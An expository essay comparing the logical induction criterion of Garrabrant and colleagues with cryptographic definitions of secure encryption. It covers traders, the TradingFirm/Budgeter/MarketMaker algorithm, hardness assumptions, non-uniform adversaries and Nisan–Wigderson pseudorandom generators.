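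To exploit a market, a trader must have limited losses in every plausible world, but it needs large gains only in some. Consider a sentence that the deductive process will never prove or refute, and a market whose price for it falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on, spending at most $1 in total. In the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, the value of its shares grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market even though the sentence is never proved. To prevent this, a market must not let the price of a sentence fall to zero unless the axioms refute it.

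### What the lower bound excludes

Gamblers have long known that they can make steady profits from a fair game by doubling the stake after every loss. Suppose the market occasionally offers, at 50 cents, shares in a new statement such as "this digit of π is odd". The digit is too distant for the trader's program to compute that day, but the deductive process settles each statement before the next one is offered. The trader first stakes $1, which buys two shares. If it loses, it stakes $2 on the next statement, then $4, and so on until it wins, and then it returns to $1.

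After k losses in a row, the trader has lost 2^k − 1 dollars and stakes 2^k dollars on the next statement, so a win leaves it $1 ahead of where it was before the run began. After ten losses, for example, it has lost $1,023 and stakes $1,024. The trader can do this within the limit on computing time because its program can rerun the deductive process to find out whether the last bet won, and writing down 2^k takes only about k digits.

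If the digits behave like coin tosses, every losing run ends, and the trader's net worth eventually passes any given amount. But 50 cents is the right price for a share in an unpredictable digit, so a criterion based only on gains would reject a market that had made no mistake. It would do so even if the trader bought one share each time instead of doubling, because the trader's net worth would then drift up and down at random and eventually pass every limit in both directions.

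The lower bound on net worth rules out both traders. A sequence of coin tosses contains losing runs of every length, and occasionally one comes early enough to cost the doubling trader more than it has won so far. With probability one, its net worth eventually falls below any given bound, so it does not exploit the market. A more careful version would stop for good rather than let its losses exceed $1,000. This trader respects a lower bound, but a losing run is certain to force it to stop eventually, and its winnings then stop growing.

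A trader can also fail to exploit a real opportunity by staking too much. Suppose that the price of a sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents forever, and the deductive process never settles it. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys 10 shares when the price is low and sells them when it is high, then does the same with 100 shares, then 1,000, and so on. With these prices, the first two rounds earn $2 and $20. In the third, the trader spends $400 on shares, which leaves it with a net worth of −$378 in the worlds where the sentence is false. After the purchase in the fourth round, its net worth in those worlds is −$3,778. The trader makes a profit in every round, but it does not exploit the market because its plausible net worth has no lower bound.

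A trader who never holds more than one share does better. Let H be the number of shares it holds at the start of the day, which is always between 0 and 1. Let L be a number that is 1 when the price is 40 cents or less, 0 when it is 45 cents or more, and changes evenly in between. Let U be 0 up to 55 cents, 1 from 60 cents, and change evenly in between. On each day the trader buys

(1 − H) × L − H × U

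shares. At 40 cents this makes its holding up to one full share, and at 60 cents it sells everything. It never pays more than 45 cents for a share or sells one for less than 55 cents, so it can never be more than 45 cents down in any world. Each full swing of the price therefore earns it at least 10 cents, and after enough swings its gains exceed any limit. With this trader, Garrabrant and colleagues proved that in a market that meets the criterion, the price of every sentence must settle down. The trader's program writes out the formulas for all the earlier values of H each day, which amounts to about 3n short definitions on day n.

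Other authors express the limit on losses as a budget. In the first version of the forecasting game that Vovk and colleagues describe, the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and must bet so that it can never become negative, whatever the other players do. In *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017), which extends logical induction to predicting sequences, a forecaster dominates a gambler if the gambler cannot make an infinite profit with a finite budget.

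### The criterion

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it, and it is then called a logical inductor over that process. In the layout of the cryptographic definition, the criterion reads:

For every polynomial-time trader T, if there is a b > 0 such that T's net worth is at least −b on every day n in every world plausible on day n, then there is also a B such that T's net worth is at most B on all those days and in all those worlds.

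Since "there is a B" comes after "for every polynomial-time trader", the limit on profits may be different for each trader.

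## What the two definitions share

Each definition relaxes an older standard that put no limit on the opponent's computing power. Goldwasser and Micali weakened Shannon's perfect secrecy by considering only attackers that run in polynomial time, and Garrabrant and colleagues weakened the classical ban on Dutch books in the same way.

### A limit, a test and a claim about every opponent

Katz and Lindell give a general form for definitions in cryptography: a scheme is "secure if no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The logical induction criterion has the same form, with a market in place of the scheme, a trader in place of the adversary and exploitation in place of the break.

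| | Secure encryption | Logical induction |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | An encryption scheme | A market's daily prices |
| Opponent | An adversary | A trader |
| Resource limit | Time polynomial in the security parameter n | Time polynomial in the day number n |
| What the opponent can use | The scheme's design and encryptions of messages it picks | The prices so far, through continuous formulas |
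| Test | Guess which of two messages a ciphertext hides | Gain without limit while risking a limited amount |
| Claim | No adversary within the limit has more than a negligible advantage | No trader within the limit exploits the market |

Both definitions limit how long the opponent can compute, but not what method it uses. Katz and Lindell call this the arbitrary adversary principle. They may assume, for example, that an adversary can obtain encryptions of messages it chooses, but they assume nothing about how it will use them, because past attempts to predict attackers' strategies have failed. The logical induction criterion likewise restricts which formulas a trader may write and how long its program may run, but not which patterns it looks for.

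Both definitions allow for opponents that nobody knows how to find. Pavlovic's *Gaming Security by Obscurity* describes how Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the pioneers of public-key cryptography, limited the computing power of Shannon's attacker. Cryptographers still assume, as Shannon did, that the attacker has unlimited powers of logic and observation. If an efficient program breaks a scheme, the scheme is insecure, even if mathematicians would need a thousand years to discover the program. Likewise, a market fails the criterion if an efficient trader exploits it, whether or not anyone could find that trader. The trader's program may also contain facts that the reasoner lacks, whereas Hacking's bookie could know no more than the person betting.

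### Why a list is not enough

A scheme checked only against known attacks may still be vulnerable to others. *AI safety mindset*, an article on LessWrong, describes someone who invented an encryption scheme as a college student in the early 1970s. The scheme added a simple stream of pseudorandom numbers to the message. The inventor reasoned that this would defeat frequency analysis, which breaks ciphers by counting letters, and believed that even governments could not read the result. But this reasoning dealt with only one attack. With many simple generators, an eavesdropper who guesses part of the message can recover that part of the stream and calculate the rest.

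Katz and Lindell use older ciphers to show that complexity does not make a scheme secure. Codebreakers defeated both the Vigenère cipher, which survived for a long time partly because people thought it complicated, and the far more complex German Enigma machine. Testing a scheme does not help much either. Ordinary software mostly works because its users do not try to make it fail, whereas attackers search for any peculiarity that will break a scheme. A designer can confirm that messages decrypt correctly and that ciphertexts look garbled without learning anything about an attack that nobody has tried, so a claim about every efficient adversary needs a proof.

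The natural way to define good reasoning about mathematics is to list desirable properties. Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 from earlier writers, but a reasoner can satisfy some of them without reasoning well. One is that probabilities should become consistent in the long run. A reasoner can satisfy this even if it is certain both that a program outputs 0 on the input 7 and that it outputs 1, and corrects itself only after running the program. Another is calibration, which means that about 80% of the statements to which a reasoner gives a probability of 80% should be true. If too few of them are, the reasoner can repair its record by also giving 80% to statements it is sure are true. Similarly, an encryption scheme that never uses its key protects the key perfectly but does not keep messages secret.

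Some of the properties also conflict, so anyone who starts from a list has to decide which ones to give up. Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964 that a reasoner who checks more and more cases of a true general statement should approach certainty about it. In 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computable method can do this while also meeting a weak consistency requirement and avoiding certainty about unproved statements.

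Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm around only two of the 17 properties: a program can compute the probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. They then proved that versions of ten others follow, including long-run consistency and calibration. They explain informally that if an efficient method can detect a pattern among logical statements that the prices don't reflect, a trader can use it to make money. The criterion therefore covers patterns that nobody has thought to list.

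Lists of expected properties and known attacks are still useful for checking a definition. Katz and Lindell advise cryptographers to ask whether a new definition implies the protections they expect and rules out the attacks they know. Garrabrant and colleagues similarly treat the ten derived properties as evidence that their criterion captures part of good reasoning. They concede that people may disagree about how well it does this, since some of the properties hold only eventually.

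### Proofs that construct an opponent

A claim about every efficient opponent is easy to use in a proof by contradiction. To show that a market meeting the criterion has some good property, one assumes that the property fails and describes an efficient trader that would profit from the failure.

The proof that prices converge uses a trader like the one that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60. Suppose the price of some sentence never settles down. Then there are a number p and a margin ε such that the price falls below p − ε on infinitely many days and rises above p + ε on infinitely many others. In the example, p is 50 cents and ε is 10 cents. A trader that buys only below p − ε/2 and sells only above p + ε/2 gains at least ε on every full swing and is never down more than p, so it exploits the market. No efficient trader can exploit a market that meets the criterion, so the price must converge.

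The proof doesn't need to explain how to find p and ε, because there is a trader of this kind for every choice of the two numbers, and none of them can exploit a market that satisfies the criterion. If a price kept swinging, the trader with the right numbers in its program would exploit the market. The proof that the price of every theorem approaches $1 works the same way. If the price approached something lower, there would be a day s by which the deductive process had published the theorem and the price had nearly settled. A trader that does nothing until day s and then buys one share a day would exploit the market. Its program contains s, even though there may have been no way to work out the number in advance.

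Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result, which they call provability induction, about theorems that the deductive process has not yet published. Imagine a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although no single proof covers all inputs. For each n, the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, however long that takes. According to the theorem, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows. The same holds for any series of theorems that an efficient program can list. They compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After enough of them had turned out to be correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before checking it.

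For the proof, suppose the price of the day's sentence is below 90 cents on infinitely many days. A trader buys the day's sentence when it is priced below 90 cents, buys less as the price rises above that, and buys nothing at 95 cents or more. It never holds more than one share in total of sentences it has not yet seen proved. To keep to this limit, it reruns the deductive process to find which old purchases are now certain to pay out.

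Every sentence in the series is a theorem, so each share the trader buys eventually becomes worth $1 in all plausible worlds, for a profit of at least 5 cents. The trader can never be down more than 95 cents, because it holds at most one unproved share at a time. Its total purchases also have no limit. If it bought less than half a share in total after some day, its earlier purchases would eventually all be proved, leaving room for at least half a share. It would then buy that much the next time the price fell below 90 cents, contradicting the assumption. Its gains therefore have no limit, and it exploits the market.

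These gains may come very slowly. If the nth sentence is proved on day 2^n, a share bought on day 10 pays off on day 1,024, and a share bought on day 1,024 pays off on a day whose number has 309 digits. The trader still counts as exploiting the market, because the definition of exploitation has no deadline.

Proofs in cryptography also begin with a supposed failure and construct an efficient algorithm from it. The college student's scheme shows how, once we replace its simple generator with a better one. Suppose the new generator turns a short random key into a long string of bits that no PPT algorithm can tell from a truly random string with more than negligible advantage. A sender encrypts one message with this string in place of a one-time pad's key. Suppose also that some PPT eavesdropper, seeing only the ciphertext, could guess correctly with probability 0.6 which of two messages it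 hides.

We could then build a solver that recognizes the generator's output:

1. The solver receives a string, which is either random or the output of the generator.
2. It runs the eavesdropper, which names two messages of equal length.
3. It picks one of the two by tossing a coin, encrypts it with the string and gives the eavesdropper the ciphertext.
4. If the eavesdropper guesses correctly, the solver answers "generator". Otherwise it answers "random".

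If the string is random, the encryption is a one-time pad, and the eavesdropper is right exactly half the time. If the string comes from the generator, the eavesdropper is right 60% of the time. The solver therefore answers "generator" 10 percentage points more often when that is the correct answer, which contradicts the assumption about the generator. The same reasoning applies to any non-negligible advantage.

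Kanav explains in online notes on such proofs that the solver embeds its own problem in its interaction with the attacker and extracts a solution from the attacker's output. The proof must show that the attacker receives the same input as in the real game, or something close enough, and that its success carries over to the solver. The solver must also be efficient, like the trader in a proof about logical induction.

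The trader proofs assume that no efficient trader exploits the market and derive properties of its prices. In the encryption proof, the corresponding claim, that no efficient adversary breaks the scheme, is the conclusion, and the premise is that a certain problem is hard. The convergence trader needs only two numbers that describe the market's fault, while the solver in the encryption proof runs the supposed attacker as a subroutine and does not depend on how the attacker works.

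Katz and Lindell note that a cryptographer could make a security proof trivial by assuming that the scheme itself is secure. They reject this because people can test a simple assumption more thoroughly, and because many schemes can share it. The trader proofs also assume that the market meets the criterion, but this is legitimate because Garrabrant and colleagues separately prove that such markets exist. Some proofs in cryptography also assume security and derive consequences from it. The casino argument starts from a secure encryption scheme and shows that no efficient player can gain noticeably from the ciphertext. The proof that the indistinguishability game implies semantic security starts from the same assumption.

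### What a stated test leaves out

A system can pass its test and still fail in a way the test does not measure. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that cryptographers had proved secure and engineers then put on smart cards. A card's power use varied as it encrypted, and an attacker who measured the variation could work out the key. The proofs did not cover this kind of leak, which engineers call a side channel, because the adversary in the encryption game receives only ciphertexts.

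Katz and Lindell reply that the mistake was in applying the definition and proofs to a device that did not fit the game, not in the definition or proofs themselves. The same scheme may be safe on a computer whose power use nobody can monitor. Engineers can also redesign the card so that its power use reveals nothing, or cryptographers can extend the definition, such as by giving the adversary a power reading with every ciphertext. Having a stated definition also makes it easier to identify what went wrong.

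Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes made the broader criticism that the mathematical style of theorem and proof often has limited relevance to cryptography. Goldreich (2006) called this "utterly wrong" and attributed it to misconceptions about theoretical research. The smart cards support a narrower criticism, that even when a proof is correct and useful, somebody still has to check that the game matches the device.

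Garrabrant and colleagues point out similar gaps in their own criterion. One is that it doesn't require a reasoner to let people direct its effort towards the questions they care about, such as Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and related statements. The logical induction algorithm has no obvious way to do this. The criterion doesn't require one because a trader's profit depends on how wrong a price is, not on whether anyone needs to know the answer.

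Another gap concerns reasoning from false premises. If someone had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, the mathematician could sensibly have answered that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, its negation implies every statement, including 1 = 2, but the earlier answer still seems better. A market's probability for A given B is its price for "A and B" divided by its price for B. If the axioms refute B, the price of B approaches zero, and the criterion no longer guarantees that the ratio is sensible. A bet on A given B is void if B is false, so once the deductive process has refuted B, the bet is void in every plausible world, and no trader can profit from an absurd price for it.

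In a 2015 discussion of theories of decision-making, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that a program choosing among three actions has to consider what would happen if it took each of them. The program is deterministic, so it will take only one, and the statements that it takes the others are logically false.

Extending the test is a less convincing reply here than it is for smart cards. Garrabrant and colleagues describe several ways to change their test, such as admitting only traders that run in linear time, letting traders bet on the pixels of a webcam image as well as on mathematics, or hiding the prices and letting traders sample truth values with the corresponding probabilities. None of these changes rewards a reasoner for thinking about the right question or for answering well from a false premise. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a program with limited computing power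 might use a partly trained logical inductor to learn which facts bear on its problem, but they call such ideas purely speculative and leave both gaps as open questions.

### Where the comparison comes from

Garrabrant and colleagues do not mention cryptography when they introduce the criterion, review related work or discuss their results. They present the criterion as a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books, and repeat this comparison in the paper's abridged version. They name Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction as the model for their algorithm. Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations, gives more weight to simpler ones and shifts weight towards those that predict well.

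Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, also introduces the criterion without comparing it to cryptography. Levine presents it alongside programs that read each other's source code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. Such a program either finds a proof in time or does not, and logical induction would let it hold a degree of confidence in the meantime. Levine elsewhere mentions cryptography as one of the fields that mathematicians mistakenly treated as somebody else's. *AI safety mindset* uses cryptography to show how easily designers overlook attacks on their own work, comparing attitudes rather than definitions.

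The connection through complexity theory is easier to document. In an essay that helped inspire the limit on bookies' computing power, Aaronson explains ignorance of logical facts using the difference in difficulty between multiplying numbers and factoring them. Much of the internet's cryptography has relied on the same difference.

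## Computing power on each side, and the need for hardness assumptions

Both definitions limit the opponent to polynomial time, but a cryptographic adversary, unlike a trader, may use randomness and, under many definitions, a different program for each key length. The defenders differ even more, because an encryption scheme must withstand attackers that compute for much longer than its users do, while a market that meets the logical induction criterion must compute for longer than the traders do.

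### Coins and advice

A trader's program tosses no coins and receives only the day number, so it always writes the same strategy for a given day. A PPT adversary can toss coins, so it may behave differently each time it runs on the same input. In Goldwasser and Micali's proof, for instance, it uses coins to multiply a number by random squares, which gives it fresh versions of the same question. If traders could toss coins, the criterion would have to specify how likely a trader must be to exploit the market. For a variant where traders sample truth values instead of seeing prices, Garrabrant and colleagues would require that the market is "almost surely" not exploited, meaning with probability one.

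Cryptographers call an adversary uniform if a single program handles every value of the security parameter n, and non-uniform if the program may change with n. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) defines a non-uniform algorithm as a polynomial-time program together with an advice string for each n, whose length is bounded by a polynomial. The program receives the nth string as an extra input, and the sequence of strings need not be computable. Goldwasser and Micali's circuits are another way to describe the same adversaries. A non-uniform adversary does not need to toss coins, because at least one sequence of tosses does at least as well as the average, and the advice can contain that sequence.

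In practice, advice represents work done before the attack. *Non-uniformity and Quantum Advice in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2022) divides a non-uniform attack into an offline part, which has unlimited time but can pass on only a limited amount of advice, and an efficient online part. The best-known example is Martin Hellman's 1980 method for inverting a function. Suppose a function f shuffles the numbers from 1 to 2^40, and the attacker wants the x for which f(x) = y. Trying every x takes up to 1.1 trillion steps. Offline, the attacker can pick a number a, follow the chain a, f(a), f(f(a)) and so on until it loops, mark every 2^20th number, and store each mark together with the mark before it. Online, the attacker applies f repeatedly, starting from y, until it reaches a mark, then jumps back to the previous mark and walks forward until it finds the number that f sends to y. This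 takes about a million steps and a table of about a million entries. The number of steps and the size of the table still grow exponentially with the length of x, so the method does not count as efficient, but it makes a 40-bit problem about as quick to solve as a 20-bit one.

Security against non-uniform adversaries is a stronger guarantee and needs stronger assumptions. *Computational Security of Quantum Encryption* (2016) proves that certain schemes for encrypting quantum data are secure against uniform adversaries, and notes that the result extends to non-uniform ones only if the schemes' building blocks are also secure against them. Some theorems in *Cryptographic Characterization of Quantum Advantage* (2024) cover only uniform adversaries, because they depend on a lemma that uses Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string, and it presupposes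 uniform programs.

Traders are uniform, which means that a trader's program can contain a fixed set of facts, such as the two thresholds in the convergence proof, but can't receive new ones each day. Without this restriction, the criterion would be impossible to meet. Suppose that the deductive process publishes the theorems of Peano arithmetic, that traders receive an advice string every day, and that on infinitely many days n, the market prices some theorem of length n below 60 cents. The advice can name these theorems. A trader can then buy one share, wait for the deductive process to publish the theorem, and buy the next share. It never has more than 60 cents at risk and gains at least 40 cents each time, so it exploits the market.

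To withstand such traders, a market would therefore have to price every theorem of length n at 60 cents or more on day n, with finitely many exceptions. By the same argument with selling in place of buying, it would have to price every refutable sentence of length n at 40 cents or less. A program could then tell provable sentences from refutable ones by checking whether a sentence of length n is priced above 50 cents on day n. No program can do this for Peano arithmetic, a fact closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, so no computable market can withstand traders with advice.

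Encryption can stay secure against an adversary with advice because the user picks the key at random after the advice is fixed, so the same advice has to help against all 2^n possible n-bit keys. A market makes no random choices, so advice can identify a sentence that the market will misprice.

The method also works for other classes of uniform traders. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, a stricter time limit would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, and a more generous one would give smarter, slower ones. One could also allow only piecewise-linear formulas, or let traders look up prices directly and output finished trades. The method needs only a program that lists all the traders and another that lists the provable sentences. Traders with advice cannot all be listed, because there are uncountably many infinite sequences of advice strings.

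### Who computes for longer

Cryptography assumes that an attacker puts substantially more effort into breaking a scheme than honest users put into running it. The University of Ottawa's *Cryptography Lecture 2* (2026) calls this basic assumption the relative effort postulate. Caesar's cipher, which shifts every letter by three places, fails by this standard because an eavesdropper can undo the shift as easily as the receiver can. In the formal definition, one fixed polynomial bounds the running time of encryption and decryption, while an adversary's running time may be any polynomial. If encryption takes n² steps, a user needs a million steps when n = 1,000, but the scheme must still withstand adversaries that take n⁴ steps (a trillion) or n^100 steps.

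An eavesdropper can always try every key, so the University of Ottawa lecture concludes that the designer of a scheme with short keys can hope, at best, for attackers to need exponentially more effort than users.

The logical induction criterion puts no limit on the market's running time, and it could not require polynomial time. If a program computed a market's prices in polynomial time, a trader could run that program and bet on the sentences that are true exactly when their own price on a certain day is below 50 cents. The computed price would determine whether to buy or sell, and the trader would exploit the market.

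The rule that strategies must be continuous does not stop this trader, which computes the price before writing its strategy. The strategy then contains only a constant, 1 or −1, which is continuous. The rule protects a market only from traders that lack the time to compute its prices. Any market that meets the criterion must therefore take more than polynomial time on at least some sentences, and the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues takes far more.

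### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has three parts, called TradingFirm, Budgeter and MarketMaker. To set the prices for day n, it does the following:

1. TradingFirm runs the first n programs on a list of all efficient traders and collects their strategies.
2. Budgeter alters each strategy so that the trader cannot lose more than a given budget.
3. TradingFirm combines the altered strategies into a single weighted sum.
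4. MarketMaker searches for prices at which this combined strategy gains almost nothing, and these become the prices for the day.

No procedure can tell in general whether a program runs in polynomial time, so TradingFirm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial, and stops each program after the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, that trader makes no trade that day. This limit makes every trader on the list efficient, and the list includes all efficient traders because each one's program is paired with a polynomial large enough to let it finish.

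Budgeter calculates how much money a trader has left in each plausible world. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and is already down $3 in some world. If today's trade could lose another $4 there, only $2 remains to cover it, so Budgeter halves the whole trade. In general it multiplies the trade by

1 / max(1, today's possible loss ÷ money left),

taking the smallest such factor over all plausible worlds. This is one of the operations that trading formulas allow, so the altered strategy is still continuous. If the original trader would have used up its budget, Budgeter also stops it from trading on any later day. A trader whose losses always stay below the budget trades exactly as before.

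If a trader exploits the market, its losses have some limit, so a version of it with a budget above that limit exploits the market too. TradingFirm cannot determine which budget is large enough, so it includes every trader with every whole-dollar budget, and gives trader number k with budget b the weight 2^−(k+b). The $1 version of the first trader has weight 1/4 and can cost the firm up to 25 cents. The $2 version has weight 1/8 and can also cost up to 25 cents, and the $3 version has weight 1/16 and can cost up to about 19 cents. All versions of the first trader together can lose at most $1, those of the second at most 50 cents, and so on, so the firm can never lose more than $2.

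Suppose that trader number 10 exploits the market and is never down by as much as $5. The firm makes the same trades at 1/32,768 of the size. A fixed fraction of an unlimited profit is still unlimited, and the other traders can reduce the firm's profit by at most $2, so the firm exploits the market if any efficient trader does. The firm has to add up infinitely many budgets, but on any given day all sufficiently large ones have no effect, because no trader could have lost that much by then. The firm can therefore combine the weights of those budgets into one number.

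MarketMaker then has only one opponent, the firm, whose formulas it receives as input. It needs prices at which the firm cannot gain, and a simple rule for adjusting prices shows that they exist. The rule adds to each sentence's price the number of shares the firm would buy at the current prices, or subtracts the number it would sell, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. If the firm's formulas are continuous, the adjusted prices vary continuously with the current ones, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so none of its trades can gain money in any world.

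For example, suppose the firm would buy 0.6 − P(φ) shares of φ and 0.5 + P(φ) − P(ψ) shares of ψ, where P stands for the day's prices. If φ costs 60 cents and ψ costs $1, the adjustment changes nothing. The firm buys no φ and a tenth of a share of ψ for 10 cents, so it breaks even if ψ is true and loses the 10 cents if ψ is false.

Repeating the adjustment does not always lead to such prices. If the firm would buy 100 × (0.5 − P(φ)) shares of φ and the price starts at 30 cents, the price jumps to $1, then alternates between 0 and $1 forever without reaching 50 cents. MarketMaker instead goes through all possible lists of fractions as prices and computes the firm's gain from each list under every assignment of true and false to the sentences the firm trades. It stops at the first list for which the gain is at most 2^−n dollars in every case. The exact solution may not consist of fractions,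 but because the formulas are continuous, some list of fractions is always close enough to pass this test. The firm's total gains then stay below $1, so it does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

This search is extremely slow. With 300 sentences, there are about 2 × 10^90 assignments to check for every list of prices. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. They do not state a running time because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

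MarketMaker sets prices without using the theorems that the deductive process has published. These theorems affect prices only through Budgeter, which ignores worlds that contradict them. Before the process publishes "1+1=2", a trader that keeps buying shares in this sentence uses up its smaller budgets, because the sentence is false in some plausible worlds. After publication those worlds no longer count, so the versions of the trader that are still trading can buy without risk, while traders that keep selling below $1 lose money and run out of budget. MarketMaker can then limit the firm's gains only by moving the price towards $1.

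### No secrets, but the last move

On each day, the market's algorithm has the trading formulas before it chooses the prices. The designer of an encryption scheme, by contrast, must publish a method that will face attacking programs written years later. The scheme can't run through all of these programs in advance, because its users compute for less time than the attackers.

A cipher's users rely on a secret rather than on having more computing power than the adversary. The University of Ottawa lecture starts from the idea that asymmetries in information make cryptography possible. It also assumes that the adversary knows every algorithm in the scheme, which is usually called Kerckhoffs's principle. One argument for the principle is that users gain nothing by hiding an algorithm, because they can put anything worth hiding into the key. A market has no key, and traders may copy its program,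 but they have too little time to run it up to the current day.

### What has to be assumed

MarketMaker's search always succeeds eventually, so Garrabrant and colleagues could prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process without assuming that any problem is hard. Secure encryption with short keys, however, is possible only if P does not equal NP, which no one has proved. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, even if finding the proof might take much longer.

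If P equals NP, no efficient encryption scheme with keys shorter than its messages is secure. Suppose the keys have n bits and the messages 2n bits. The adversary picks two messages at random, m₀ and m₁, receives an encryption of one of them, and tests whether some key decrypts it to m₀. This problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed key by decrypting, so if P equals NP, the adversary can solve it in polynomial time. If the ciphertext encrypts m₀, the answer is yes. If it encrypts m₁, the answer is almost always no, because the 2^n keys decrypt it to at most 2^n of the 2^(2n) possible messages, and the chance that m₀ is among them is at most 2^−n. The adversary can therefore tell which message was encrypted nearly every time.

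Proving even one such scheme secure would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. That question was still open at the end of October 2026, according to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a Chinese news article on another result in complexity theory. Even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough for cryptography, because it would show only that every efficient program fails on some instances of a problem, while an encryption scheme needs a problem that is hard for nearly every randomly chosen key.

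Cryptographers therefore base their proofs on hardness assumptions, unproved statements that particular problems have no efficient solution. Goldwasser and Micali's assumption about recognizing squares is one example. The reductions in their proof are valid whether or not the assumption is true, but they guarantee security only if it is.

Long-standing assumptions sometimes fail. The news article by 许 concerns one of them, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. The hypothesis is about a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names a position for each of three switches, and is satisfied if at least one of them is in its named position. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to find out whether some setting satisfies all the rules must grow exponentially with n. An OpenAI model refuted this in October 2026 by finding a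 method whose time grows more slowly. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 switches and rules, far more than any computer could store.

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves certain problems about structured lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) in roughly n^(c log n) steps for some constant c. Cryptographers had based new encryption standards on the assumption that such problems are hard even for quantum computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), judged that the attack falls far short of breaking those standards at their current sizes. The result weakens the grounds for believing that some schemes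 meet the definition of secure encryption, but does not change the definition itself.

Hardness matters in logical induction when one asks what the prices will be. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents if the digits look random to every reasoner with the same running time as the market. Nobody has proved that the digits look random in this sense. If some efficient method predicts them, the prices must eventually reflect its predictions. If the market's program has enough time to predict the digits but no trader does, the theorem does not determine the price. A market can meet the criterion in all three cases.

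### Generators that outrun their opponents

Complexity theory also has a defender that computes for longer than its opponents. Pseudorandom generators, like the one that repaired the college student's scheme, stretch a short random seed into a longer string to fool opponents called distinguishers. In cryptography, the generator runs in a fixed polynomial time, while the distinguishers may take much longer. In "Hardness vs Randomness" (1994), Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson designed generators for another purpose, which lets the generators take longer than the distinguishers.

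They wanted to remove coin tosses from programs. Suppose a program takes m steps, tosses coins, and gives the right answer two thirds of the time. If a generator's output fools every test of about m steps, the program must be right nearly as often when it uses this output instead of coins. One can then run the program with the output from each possible seed and take the majority answer. The seeds must be short enough that all of them can be tried, but the generator itself may take m³ or m¹⁰ steps, because the program's running time is known in advance and the generator will never have to fool a test that runs longer.

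The construction starts from a function f that small circuits cannot compute much better than by guessing. In a toy version, the seed has 25 bits, written in a grid of five rows and five columns, each numbered from 0 to 4. A curve passes through one square in each column x, in the row given by the remainder when a + bx + cx² is divided by 5. Each of a, b and c can take five values, so there are 125 curves, and any two share at most two squares. The generator applies f to the five bits on each curve and outputs the 125 results.

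If a small circuit could tell these 125 bits from random ones, then a small circuit could also predict one of them from the earlier ones better than by guessing. This follows from replacing the bits with random ones one at a time, as in Goldwasser and Micali's proof for long messages. We can then fix the 20 seed bits that are not on the predicted bit's curve, using the values that make the prediction most accurate. Each earlier output bit now depends on at most two of the remaining five seed bits, so a table with four entries gives its value. Together, the tables and the predicting circuit form a small circuit that computes f better than by guessing, which contradicts the choice of f. With longer seeds and more complicated curves, the same argument works for outputs exponentially longer than the seed.

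These generators still need the unproved assumption that there is a function f that a program can compute in time exponential in the length of its input, but that circuits need exponential size to compute on noticeably more than half of all inputs. Impagliazzo and Wigderson later showed that it is enough if every small circuit fails on at least one input of each length. Most functions are this hard, because there are far more functions than small circuits, but no one has proved this for a function that a program can compute in exponential time. Unlike the assumptions behind encryption, this one does not require P to differ from NP. If P equalled NP, a program could use fast search methods to find a hard function within the time limit, and the assumption would be true.

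A generator with still more time would need no hardness assumption. Suppose the distinguishers are all the programs that can be written in 1,000 bits and finish within some time limit. There are at most 2^1000 of them. A standard calculation shows that nearly every list of 65,536 random strings fools them all, meaning that each distinguisher accepts the same share of the list as of all strings, to within 10 percentage points. A generator could find such a list by brute force, running every distinguisher on every string, and then use a 16-bit seed to pick one entry. Like MarketMaker's search, this search is certain to succeed but takes exponentially long. A Nisan–Wigderson generator is allowed only polynomially more time than its distinguishers, which is too little for the search, so it has to rely on the hardness of f.

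## What counts as a win: unlimited profit or a non-negligible advantage

An adversary needs a non-negligible advantage to win, while a trader needs unlimited profit at limited risk. Small successes don't count as wins in either case, but the thresholds differ. Some errors that would count as a break in cryptography bring a trader only limited profit, and some that a cryptographer would ignore can bring a trader unlimited profit.

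### Separate games and a single account

The encryption game starts afresh at each value of the security parameter n, so an adversary's results at n = 100 don't affect its advantage at n = 101. The advantage at n is based on the adversary's probability of winning, which is roughly the share of games it would win if it played many times at that n, with a fresh key each time.

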